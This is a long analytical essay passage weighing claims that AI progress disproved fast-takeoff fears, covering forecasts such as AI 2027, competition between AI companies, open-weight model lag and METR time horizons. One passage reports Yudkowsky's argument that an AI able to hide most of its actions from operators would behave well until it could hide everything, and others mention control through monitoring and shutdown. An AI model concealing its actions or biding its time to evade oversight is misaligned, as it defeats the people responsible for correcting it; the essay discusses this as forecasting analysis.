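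Mistakes can also slow adoption. In a debate published as Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that the consequences of errors explained much about where AI agents worked well. He found tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop on the web. A reader can correct a bad sentence in a report, but a wrong purchase costs money. Lichtenberg reported that economists at the Federal Reserve thought AI would most likely raise productivity significantly, but that the gain would depend on how quickly and thoroughly firms adopted it.

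This argument is probably the strongest support for Sacks's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on one launch or on companies remaining evenly matched. But it applies better to the wider economy than to a takeoff. A hospital may need years to test an AI system and retrain its staff, whereas an AI company can use its own models in its research almost immediately. Recursive self-improvement could therefore begin where these obstacles are weakest.

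Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss whether people could control very capable AI, which Sacks did not. They expect control to come from many ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring a system, limiting what it can access and being able to shut it off, and not only from giving it the right values. Although they call AI "normal", they still want governments to adopt policies that help society withstand and recover from harm, and they oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

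### Where they agreed

All these people doubted in 2025 that AI was about to leap to superintelligence. Marcus and Newport thought progress was slowing, while Sacks and Cowen praised how much the models had improved. Their dates for AGI ranged from April 2025 to the late 2030s. Sacks relied much more than the others on competition between companies as a source of safety, and not all of the others shared his and Krishnan's dislike of heavy regulation.

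One of their arguments could also fail without the others failing. If training larger models were enough to produce a breakthrough, Marcus's case would be weaker, but Narayanan and Kapoor's would mostly hold because organisations would still need time to adopt the result. If one company pulled far ahead, Sacks would lose his main evidence, but Cowen could still expect institutions to slow the technology's effects.

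## Whether pessimists had predicted a takeoff by 2025

Sacks's claim holds only if the pessimists had expected a takeoff to be under way by the summer of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known pessimist, told him on X that this was "Bad history". Yudkowsky granted that conversational AI had come more easily than he expected, but said that an intelligence explosion means AI sharply improving AI. Sacks himself had said this was not happening, so their disagreement was about what the pessimists had forecast.

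The definition behind this defence is much older than ChatGPT, so Yudkowsky did not make it up afterwards. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines. He thought the main unknown was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the web forum LessWrong, has a similar definition, though it also covers an AI that makes itself more powerful by seizing computers across the internet. A chatbot that gets better because human developers worked on it meets neither definition.

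By 2022 some pessimists had also stopped treating self-improvement as a necessary first step. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote that year that the big update of the past decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic abilities before it had improved itself much. He still thought a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly reach heights that "leave humans in the dust". Sacks used almost the same phrase to describe a separate prediction, that the leading AI would leave the *other AIs* in the dust.

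### The debate of 2021

Pessimists also disagreed about how sudden a takeoff would be. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that it would be gradual. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through the essay passage by passage and objects to most of it.

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if the world's economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano's point was that people would see extraordinary changes some years before superintelligence.

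He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the smarter one. The incredibly intelligent AI would therefore arrive in a world where, as he put it, "crazy stuff is already happening".

Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI, but he did not accept that it would have nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees, he pointed out, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in how well computers played. He also thought that some abilities are useless until they are complete. An AI that can hide only 95%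 of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait to act until it is certain it can hide everything. An AI slightly worse than one that can redesign itself may just be a helpful laboratory tool.

Christiano answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when humans happened to evolve. AI companies are trying to make useful machines, he said, and technologies usually improve fairly smoothly at whatever their makers are aiming for. Yudkowsky replied that this was an argument from ignorance. He said human evolution had shown that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities, and he saw no good reason to assume that AI developers would find such a change only after the economy had had time to double.

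In the transcript, Yudkowsky also expected people to see very little beforehand. His main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Elsewhere he summarized his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Neither man gave 2025 as the date in this exchange.

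Sacks's observations do not contradict Yudkowsky's forecast, because several companies selling gradually better chatbots is business as usual. The observations do not confirm the forecast either, since someone who thinks AGI is impossible would have predicted the same thing. If they favour any of the pessimists, it is probably Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that his "boring" picture looked better every year because AI models that wrote mediocre code were already making programmers a little more efficient. This suggested to him that AI would take over AI research at about the same time as other work, and that progress would speed up gradually.

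### What *AI 2027* expected of 2025

*AI 2027*, a more specific forecast, appeared four months before GPT-5. It is a month-by-month story about a takeoff, and its lead author was Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher. His 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The 2021 forecast stopped at 2026, and Kokotajlo promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, which he founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write.

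In the story, the AI agents of mid-2025 are "impressive in theory" but "in practice unreliable", and social media is full of stories about tasks they bungled. The best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. In late 2025 a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, to train a model with about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. It focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Agents keep improving gradually through 2026. The intelligence explosion comes in 2027, when agents become good enough at coding to accelerate AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

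So in the pessimists' most detailed story of a fast takeoff, AI assistants were unreliable in summer 2025, when Sacks was writing, and the takeoff came about two years later. The story's forecasts for 2025 were specific enough to check, and in February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared them with what had happened.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened, according to the AI Futures Project |
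|---|---|---|
| Leading company's margin, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group estimated that, overall, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group said its members' expected dates had moved later during 2025.

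This miss is in the direction Sacks would have predicted. But expecting a takeoff in 2027 and then moving it back by a year or two is a much smaller mistake than expecting one in 2025. The pessimists also weren't the only ones who expected too high a score on that test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's results in advance. The respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the AI Futures Project gives the actual figure as 81%. The respondents underestimated what the AI companies would earn, guessing only about half the actual amount.

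Other well-known forecasts were for similar dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). At the end of August 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought that companies could build what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, thought that was much too soon. He also wrote that almost nobody had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at 50% or more.

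A few people probably did expect a takeoff by 2025. It would be hard to prove that nobody did, because no single text unites the people who worry about AI safety, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. But Sacks wrote about "the Doomer narratives" in general, and the best-known ones did not include a takeoff by that date.

### The lead that did not appear

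Sacks's second charge holds up better. In the last line of his post, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it, he called the spread of AI capabilities among rival companies good news "that the Doomers did not expect". Several influential pessimists had expected one project to get well ahead of the others.

The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky later described Hanson's position, adapting AI to any task needs many components, which a whole market of companies develops and shares, so no single laboratory should get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought one could. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go without studying human games and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in three days. Outsiders couldn't simply build their own, he argued, either because Google had special chips or because DeepMind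 had expertise that others lacked. The language models of 2025 looked more like Hanson's market. (Hanson had his own problems, since he expected computer emulations of human brains to arrive before AGI.)

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" also remained important to later writers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once. In its scenario, America is three months ahead of China, and China considers striking American data centres because it expects to lose everything. A three-month lead is therefore enough for a decisive advantage in the scenario. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, no American company was that far ahead of its closest rival at the end of 2025.

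Even that estimate may overstate how orderly the race is. A reader commented below the grading that it left out which company was in front, and that the word "lead" no longer fitted companies that were ahead in different areas. Sacks had made a similar point about specialisation.

Aschenbrenner made a related mistake about open-weight models, which he expected to fade as the leading companies pulled away. Sacks had predicted "a major role" for open models. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, the prediction about open models, as clearly wrong. It adds that this error weakens his argument about competition between countries.

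### Warnings without a date

A few weeks after Sacks's post, Mowshowitz responded to both Marcus's essay about the "fever dream" of superintelligence and similar claims from the White House. He asked readers to imagine someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a war between the great powers is increasing. In 1911, three years before the First World War, this person sees that no war has happened and announces that the fever dream is finally fading.

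The analogy shows that a few quiet years do not refute a warning about a growing risk, but not that the warning about AI is correct. Mowshowitz chose 1906 knowing that war came in 1914, and a critic could just as easily choose one of the many predicted disasters that never came. But people who worried about war in 1906 could point to things others could check, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany. If war had required those tensions to grow, and they had faded instead, the worriers would have had to reconsider.

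It is less clear what would make some pessimists reconsider. Barnett and his two colleagues direct their charge of unfalsifiability mainly at Yudkowsky and Soares, who published a book together in September 2025. (Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the argument, because they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.) Yudkowsky has sometimes made the charge easy to believe. In a published chat, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks him whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any predictions about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answers that none especially come to mind, and that on his view of the future this is not something he is "supposed to know".

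Christiano raised the same problem with Soares in 2022. He asked for predictions about the next five years, and said that if they agreed on all of them, Soares should not cite events from those years as evidence for his view over Christiano's. Soares preferred to predict the results of particular experiments, because his expectations about the near future in general were not very definite. But if a theory makes no distinctive predictions for five years, events in those years can neither support nor refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that the approach to a takeoff will look ordinary, but if so, ordinary years are not evidence for their view.

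Even so, their view is not compatible with everything. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 transcript that world output would not double over four years before the end came, and he called this "massively overdetermined", meaning that he had more than enough reasons to believe it. If AI drives growth of 19% a year for four years and nobody dies, he will have been wrong about how sudden the change is. His 2013 paper implies another test. Suppose AI takes over most of the work of AI research and progress hardly speeds up. The return on cognitive reinvestment would then be low, and an explosion would look much less likely. (How far AI already speeds up AI research is a separate dispute.)

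The AI Futures Project made forecasts that can be checked sooner. In its scenario, by the end of 2026, AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9, and the leading company earns $55 billion a year. The group also tracks time horizons, the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On a typical path at the scenario's speed, AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Results far below these figures would count against a takeoff in 2027, though the group warned that it would probably still be hard to be very confident either way at the end of 2026.

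How much the events of August 2025 should change a person's mind about the theory of a runaway takeoff depends on what the theory predicted for that month. In an invented example, a reader thinks the theory has a 30% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, it is then true in 300 and false in 700, and the example assumes that no runaway ever happens in those 700.

If a reader gives the theory a 30% chance of being true, it holds in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds. If the theory gave a 5% chance of a takeoff by August 2025, the absence of one rules out 15 of those 300 worlds. The theory is then true in 285 of the remaining 985, so the reader's belief should fall from 30% to about 29%. If the theory gave an 80% chance, 240 worlds are ruled out and the theory is true in only 60 of the remaining 760, so belief should fall to about 8%. Sacks wrote as if the theory had given an 80% chance,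 but a forecast like *AI 2027*, which put the takeoff in 2027, is much closer to the 5% case.

The closeness of the race could reasonably change the reader's mind more than the absence of a runaway. Suppose the reader starts with a 30% belief in the theory, so that it is true in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds. Suppose also that the chance of one company being clearly ahead by August 2025 was 50% if the theory is true and 30% if it is false. No company was clearly ahead, which fits 150 of the 300 worlds where the theory is true and 490 of the 700 where it is false. Belief therefore falls noticeably, from 30% to about 23%. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had claimed only a drop of that size.

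The same arithmetic applies to a warning that gives odds instead of a single date. If the theory implies a 50% chance of a runaway by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040, a reader who started out 30% confident in it should be about 18% confident if none has happened by 2030, and about 4% if none has happened by 2040.

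## Whether close competition rules out a takeoff

Sacks took leapfrogging among AI companies as evidence against a rapid takeoff, in which he said it "shouldn't be possible." Elon Musk, whose company xAI was one of the competitors, thought that companies were overtaking one another during a takeoff. He replied to Sacks on X that AI was taking off extremely fast, and that the companies stayed level because people and ideas kept moving between them.

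Musk therefore accepted Sacks's observation but explained it differently. Sacks thought the companies were level because none of them had a self-improving AI, while Musk thought it was because they soon learned whatever one of them discovered. Musk's own company was some evidence for this. He founded xAI in 2023, and two years later Marcus judged GPT-5 barely better than xAI's Grok 4. A May 2026 Lawfare article makes a similar point about the rivalry between America and China. It calls AI knowledge "leaky" because competitors quickly copy it and "distil" it, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

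If knowledge leaks this easily, Sacks is probably right that no company will monopolise AI. But his argument against a takeoff is weaker, because leaks would keep companies close together whether AI improved slowly or quickly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks and governance of AI at the University of Cambridge, also replied, citing his own paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He accepted Sacks's description of the race at the time, but not all the conclusions Sacks drew from it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, quotes him calling the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because people who believe in it may bring it about.

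Even so, he thinks the nature of the race could change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists what the strongest version of the race story assumes. Two of the assumptions are that AI can accelerate AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely or even extend it. He considers it plausible that AI development will reach such a point, which he calls a "phase change."

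Physicists use the term "phase change" for events such as water freezing. Water at 1°C flows much as it does at 20°C, so a thermometer is a much better way to predict freezing than watching the flow. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the closeness of the companies is similarly a poor way to predict a takeoff, and the share of AI research that AI does would be a better one.

Not everyone expects such a point. The Lawfare article argues that competition over AI, at least in military uses, is not a race because it has no finish line and dangerous abilities just accumulate. This disagreement matters more to Sacks's claim than the test scores do. A close race may well stay close unless there is a phase change, in which case companies could be level until shortly before one of them became impossible to catch.

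### Overtaking at any speed

Companies can leapfrog each other however fast AI improves. In an invented example, two companies progress at the same rate and each releases a model every six months. Their releases alternate, so a new model comes out every three months and the lead changes hands four times a year. If capability doubles every seven months, each new model is about 35% more capable than the rival's latest.

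Now suppose capability doubles every month and the two rivals take turns releasing a model every three months. Each new model is then eight times as capable as the one before it. Over a year, capability grows about 4,000-fold, which would count as a takeoff, even though the lead changes hands four times.

So Sacks's bracketed remark is too strong. Leapfrogging stops only if the leader starts to improve faster than its rivals, and a takeoff could make this happen if the leader had an AI researcher that nobody else could use or copy. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a central belief of people who expect one country or company to dominate. They write that once AI does most of the research, any gap "could only grow over time", so even a small lead would become insurmountable.

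Whether the leading company pulls away from a rival depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose the rival builds an equally good AI researcher three months after the leader and then follows the same path. It reaches every level of capability three months late, so the lead in months never grows. If both companies' capabilities double at a steady rate, the ratio between them also stays the same, although the absolute difference increases. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shrinks. The lead in months grows only if the rival lacks something, such as computer chips or a crucial idea, or if the leader uses its three months to obstruct the rival.

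### What three months are worth

A constant delay can still look very different at different speeds. If D is the number of months in which capability doubles, a rival three months behind trails by this factor:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(3/D)

The table uses three values of D. Seven months is the long-run doubling time that the evaluation group METR found for time horizons, 3.6 months is METR's estimate from November 2026, and one month is invented.

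| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Rival's time horizon if the leader's is 10 hours | Delay that would keep the advantage at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 7.4 hours | 3 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 5.6 hours | 47 days |
| 1 month | 8 times | 1.25 hours | 13 days |

At the slowest of these speeds, most customers would have trouble telling the leader's model from that of a rival three months behind, and someone comparing their scores would say they were clustered. At the fastest, with the same three-month gap, most people would call the leader dominant, because its model could do more than a day's work on its own while the rival's could do only a little over an hour's.

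The last column is a problem for Musk's explanation. If discoveries take about three months to spread between companies through people and ideas, the companies can stay roughly level while capability doubles every seven months. If capability doubled every month, discoveries would have to spread in 13 days to keep the companies equally level. Engineers seldom change jobs and become useful that quickly. Distillation might be faster, but a rival can only distil a model it can query.

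The arithmetic therefore supports part of Sacks's argument. In a fast enough takeoff, the leading models would probably stop scoring close together, even if they kept overtaking one another. Their similar scores in August 2025 are good evidence that no company was publicly going through such a takeoff then.

Capability is not a single quantity, and tests can hide differences between models as well as exaggerate them. When several models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close even if one model is much better than the others, so close scores may only mean that the test is too easy.

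### What companies keep to themselves

Sacks compared released models. The longer a company waits to release its best work, the less its released models reveal about its current capabilities, and this wait has varied a good deal. The journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it already had a far more capable model, and ChatGPT ran on technology that was almost a year old. After OpenAI released GPT-4, its competitors hurried to catch up, and companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

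On Lovely's account, then, the summer of 2025 was a fairly good time to judge companies by their products. Competition forced them to show what they had. (The better models that Altman said OpenAI could not yet offer are a partial exception.)

By the following spring a leading company was again holding back its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

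A comparison of the models on general sale would therefore have missed one of the strongest models for about two months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and judged Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding such flaws in practice.

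Mythos is an imperfect example of a secret lead, since Anthropic announced it and restricted it because of what outsiders might do with it, not to get ahead in research. But anyone who judges the companies by their products has to assume that commercial pressure makes them sell their best models at once, and the case shows that it doesn't always do so.

Lovely expects the pressure to weaken much further if AI learns to do AI research. He thinks no company is likely to stun the world again as OpenAI did with GPT-4 "until and unless" one of them automates research and development. That company would then have "a powerful incentive" to keep quiet and use the system to improve its own work. Releasing the system would bring in money, but would also show competitors what was possible and let them train their own models on its answers.

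Such a lead would be hard to notice at first, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose an AI does a tenth of a company's research work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The research then goes 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, times as fast. In a year the company gains roughly 1.3 months on a rival with no such help, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary differences in release dates. If the AI does half the work, the company gains a year every year. If it does nine-tenths, it gains nine years. In practice, experiments take time and the rival will have AI of its own, but most of the advantage still comes late, when AI does most of the work. If AI was still doing a small part of the research in 2025, one would expect no runaway leader that year, whether or not one emerges later.

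Arguing from hidden models is risky, because someone who believes that one company is secretly ahead can explain away any evidence that the companies are evenly matched. But a long deception would be difficult. The company would have to pay for enormous data centres without selling its best product, and its staff could still leave for other companies and take what they knew with them, as Musk said. It could sell older or weaker models in the meantime, but if it had an AI that excelled at AI research, even those should start to improve faster than its competitors' models. A secret lead of a few months is quite plausible, but one that lasted for years with no trace in products, spending or gossip is not.

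### What the close race does count against

Sacks still has a good point about power. Axios took his main message to be that the fear of one model dominating the others now looked far-fetched. The evidence does make such dominance less likely. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, likewise argues that a decisive lead over competitors is hard to establish.

Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the length of the takeoff suggests that a close race rules out many scenarios in which a moderately fast takeoff leaves one company in charge. In *AI 2027* the leading company is up to nine months ahead, so it could complete an eight-month takeoff before its nearest rival began one. The AI Futures Project thought that nobody was more than two months ahead at the end of 2025. With a two-month lead, only a takeoff shorter than two months would finish before the rival's began. A close race still allows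 scenarios in which the takeoff lasts a few weeks, or in which the lead grows along the way.

Some AI companies had themselves predicted a lasting lead. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch, reported by TechCrunch, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They also quote Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. No such explosion had happened by August 2025, so Sacks's evidence hardly affects Aschenbrenner's claim. The pitch named specific years, and its prediction has not held up well so far.

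A company could also pull away for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, might gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A better model attracts more users, who provide more feedback. The essay also treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability, because revenue pays for further investment. This is closer to the ordinary consolidation that Sacks thought possible than to a takeoff.

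### How close the race was in 2026

In July 2026 Musk changed his mind about the order of the companies, writing that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He added that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. By his own judgement, then, the movement of people and ideas had not kept the companies at the same level.

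But the lead was not overwhelming. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that Sacks considered Kimi K3 "at or near the frontier" on other tests too.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the leading models in late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points and Kimi scored 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. The top models from four companies were within five points of one another, which is a clear case of the clustering Sacks described.

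Kimi did not stay close for long. By 4 December it was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in the meantime. On 17 November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The range of 11 to 12 points suggests that the best closed models were only about a point apart. Unless the firm changed its scoring over the period, Kimi's deficit roughly quadrupled in six weeks, so any claim about clustering depends heavily on the date of the comparison.

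Measuring how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones gives a steadier picture. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average delay of three months in October 2025, the measurement closest in time to Sacks's post, and four months for the first part of 2026. Open-weight models are a demanding test of Sacks's picture, because anyone can download them. If they are three or four months behind, an ability that only one company has is unlikely to stay exclusive for long.

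However, public test scores may make the race look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind the best closed models on the nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The most likely explanation is that companies tune their models for the public tests, as Palihapitiya said on Sacks's podcast. The comparison is between open and closed models, but the same tuning could also hide differences among the closed ones.

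The delay also varies between skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The delay had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was then the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

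Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap, so it no longer mattered much whom Anthropic allowed to use Mythos. On these measurements the gap had narrowed but not closed, and a delay of several months helps people who have to repair software before attackers can exploit it. Open models can still do harm, however. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Sacks welcomed the spread of ability as a protection against monopoly, but it also gives more people the means to make such attacks.

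The overall delay was thus about three months in both October 2025 and December 2026, though the later figure uses Raschka's different measure. If capability doubled every seven months at the earlier date and every 3.6 months at the later one, the capability gap from a three-month delay grew from a factor of 1.35 to one of 1.8. Epoch AI's general index shows no such change, at least up to May 2026. A three-month delay corresponded to about 7 points in the first measurement and a four-month delay to about 8 points in the second, or roughly two points per month both times.

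## Whether AI progress was slowing

Sacks had praised the improvement in recent models, but many people read his post as confirmation of a slowdown because it came out while the press was announcing one. Lovely collected some of the headlines in Obsolete. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate who did not think GPT-5 had failed, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" in Washington were asking him about its failure.

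### Compared with what

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought GPT-5 was basically on trend. He called the truth "pretty mundane", saying OpenAI had overhyped a good model and mishandled its launch. But he also called the trend "pretty nuts", because the world would change radically if it continued. The researcher Daniel Eth asked what people would say when another company released something better. They might then say that OpenAI had lost its lead, rather than that AI progress had stalled. One company's weak release is poor evidence about a whole field, especially one as competitive as Sacks described.

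Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, argued that the name GPT-5 had misled people. OpenAI had taught them to expect a much larger model with each new number, but GPT-5 was not much larger. It was a refinement that would once have had a name like GPT-4.5, so nobody should have expected a leap. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) quotes Altman's reason for not building a larger model. "We could go make another giant model," he said, but OpenAI lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who would want it, so it made one that was cheap to run. A sceptic like Marcus could answer that if larger models were worth their cost, somebody would be selling them. That is a fair point about economics, but it doesn't show that a larger model would have been no more capable.

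Lovely objected that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas in 2023 people had compared GPT-4 with technology from before the chatbot boom. He wrote that GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading tests and GPT-5 scored 69. By his figures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%.

New Scientist had said that on many tests the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one before it. When Lovely asked which tests, the reporter named two. One was HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. No model after GPT-4 could repeat that 67-point gain, because only 33 points remained. But the share of problems the model got wrong fell from 33% to 6.6%, a fivefold improvement.

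Epoch AI added that OpenAI had released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but companies had released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. People therefore saw the later improvement in small steps. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He wrote that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 "are fooling themselves".

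Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, made a short video about product tiers. In Mowshowitz's summary, models at any given price and speed keep improving steadily, but progress looks slowest in the fast models that most people use, quicker in the "thinking" models, and quickest in the most expensive models and those that companies keep to themselves. Brundage had a personal reason to make the video, because the Financial Times had quoted him saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI but left out his next sentence, that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The paper restored the sentence after he complained.

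### How METR measures a time horizon

All these replies depend on comparing models released years apart, but most tests are either too hard for the old model or too easy for the new one. Time horizons avoid this problem by using tasks of very different lengths. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software and AI research, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model itself works.

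METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points make b about 0.8. GPT-5 would then complete a ten-minute task about nine times in ten and an eight-hour task about one time in four.

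Lovely gives METR's estimates for the earlier models too, and the number of doublings follows from them.

| Step | Change in 50% horizon | Growth | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33 times | 5.1 | 34 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times | 4.8 | 29 | 6.1 |

Progress was slightly faster in the second period. Lovely thought the figures suggested "a relative slowdown", because the horizon grew by 3,230% in the first period and 2,640% in the second, though he noted that the second was five months shorter. That difference is enough to reverse his conclusion, since at the earlier pace GPT-5 would have had a horizon of only about 1 hour 40 minutes.

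According to tdo, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, so GPT-5's was about 1.5 times as long. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before. If horizons double every seven months, they should grow by a factor of about 1.5 in four months. GPT-5 was therefore almost exactly on the old trend, but few people would have noticed the difference from o3 in a day's use, so an ordinary amount of progress could disappoint them.

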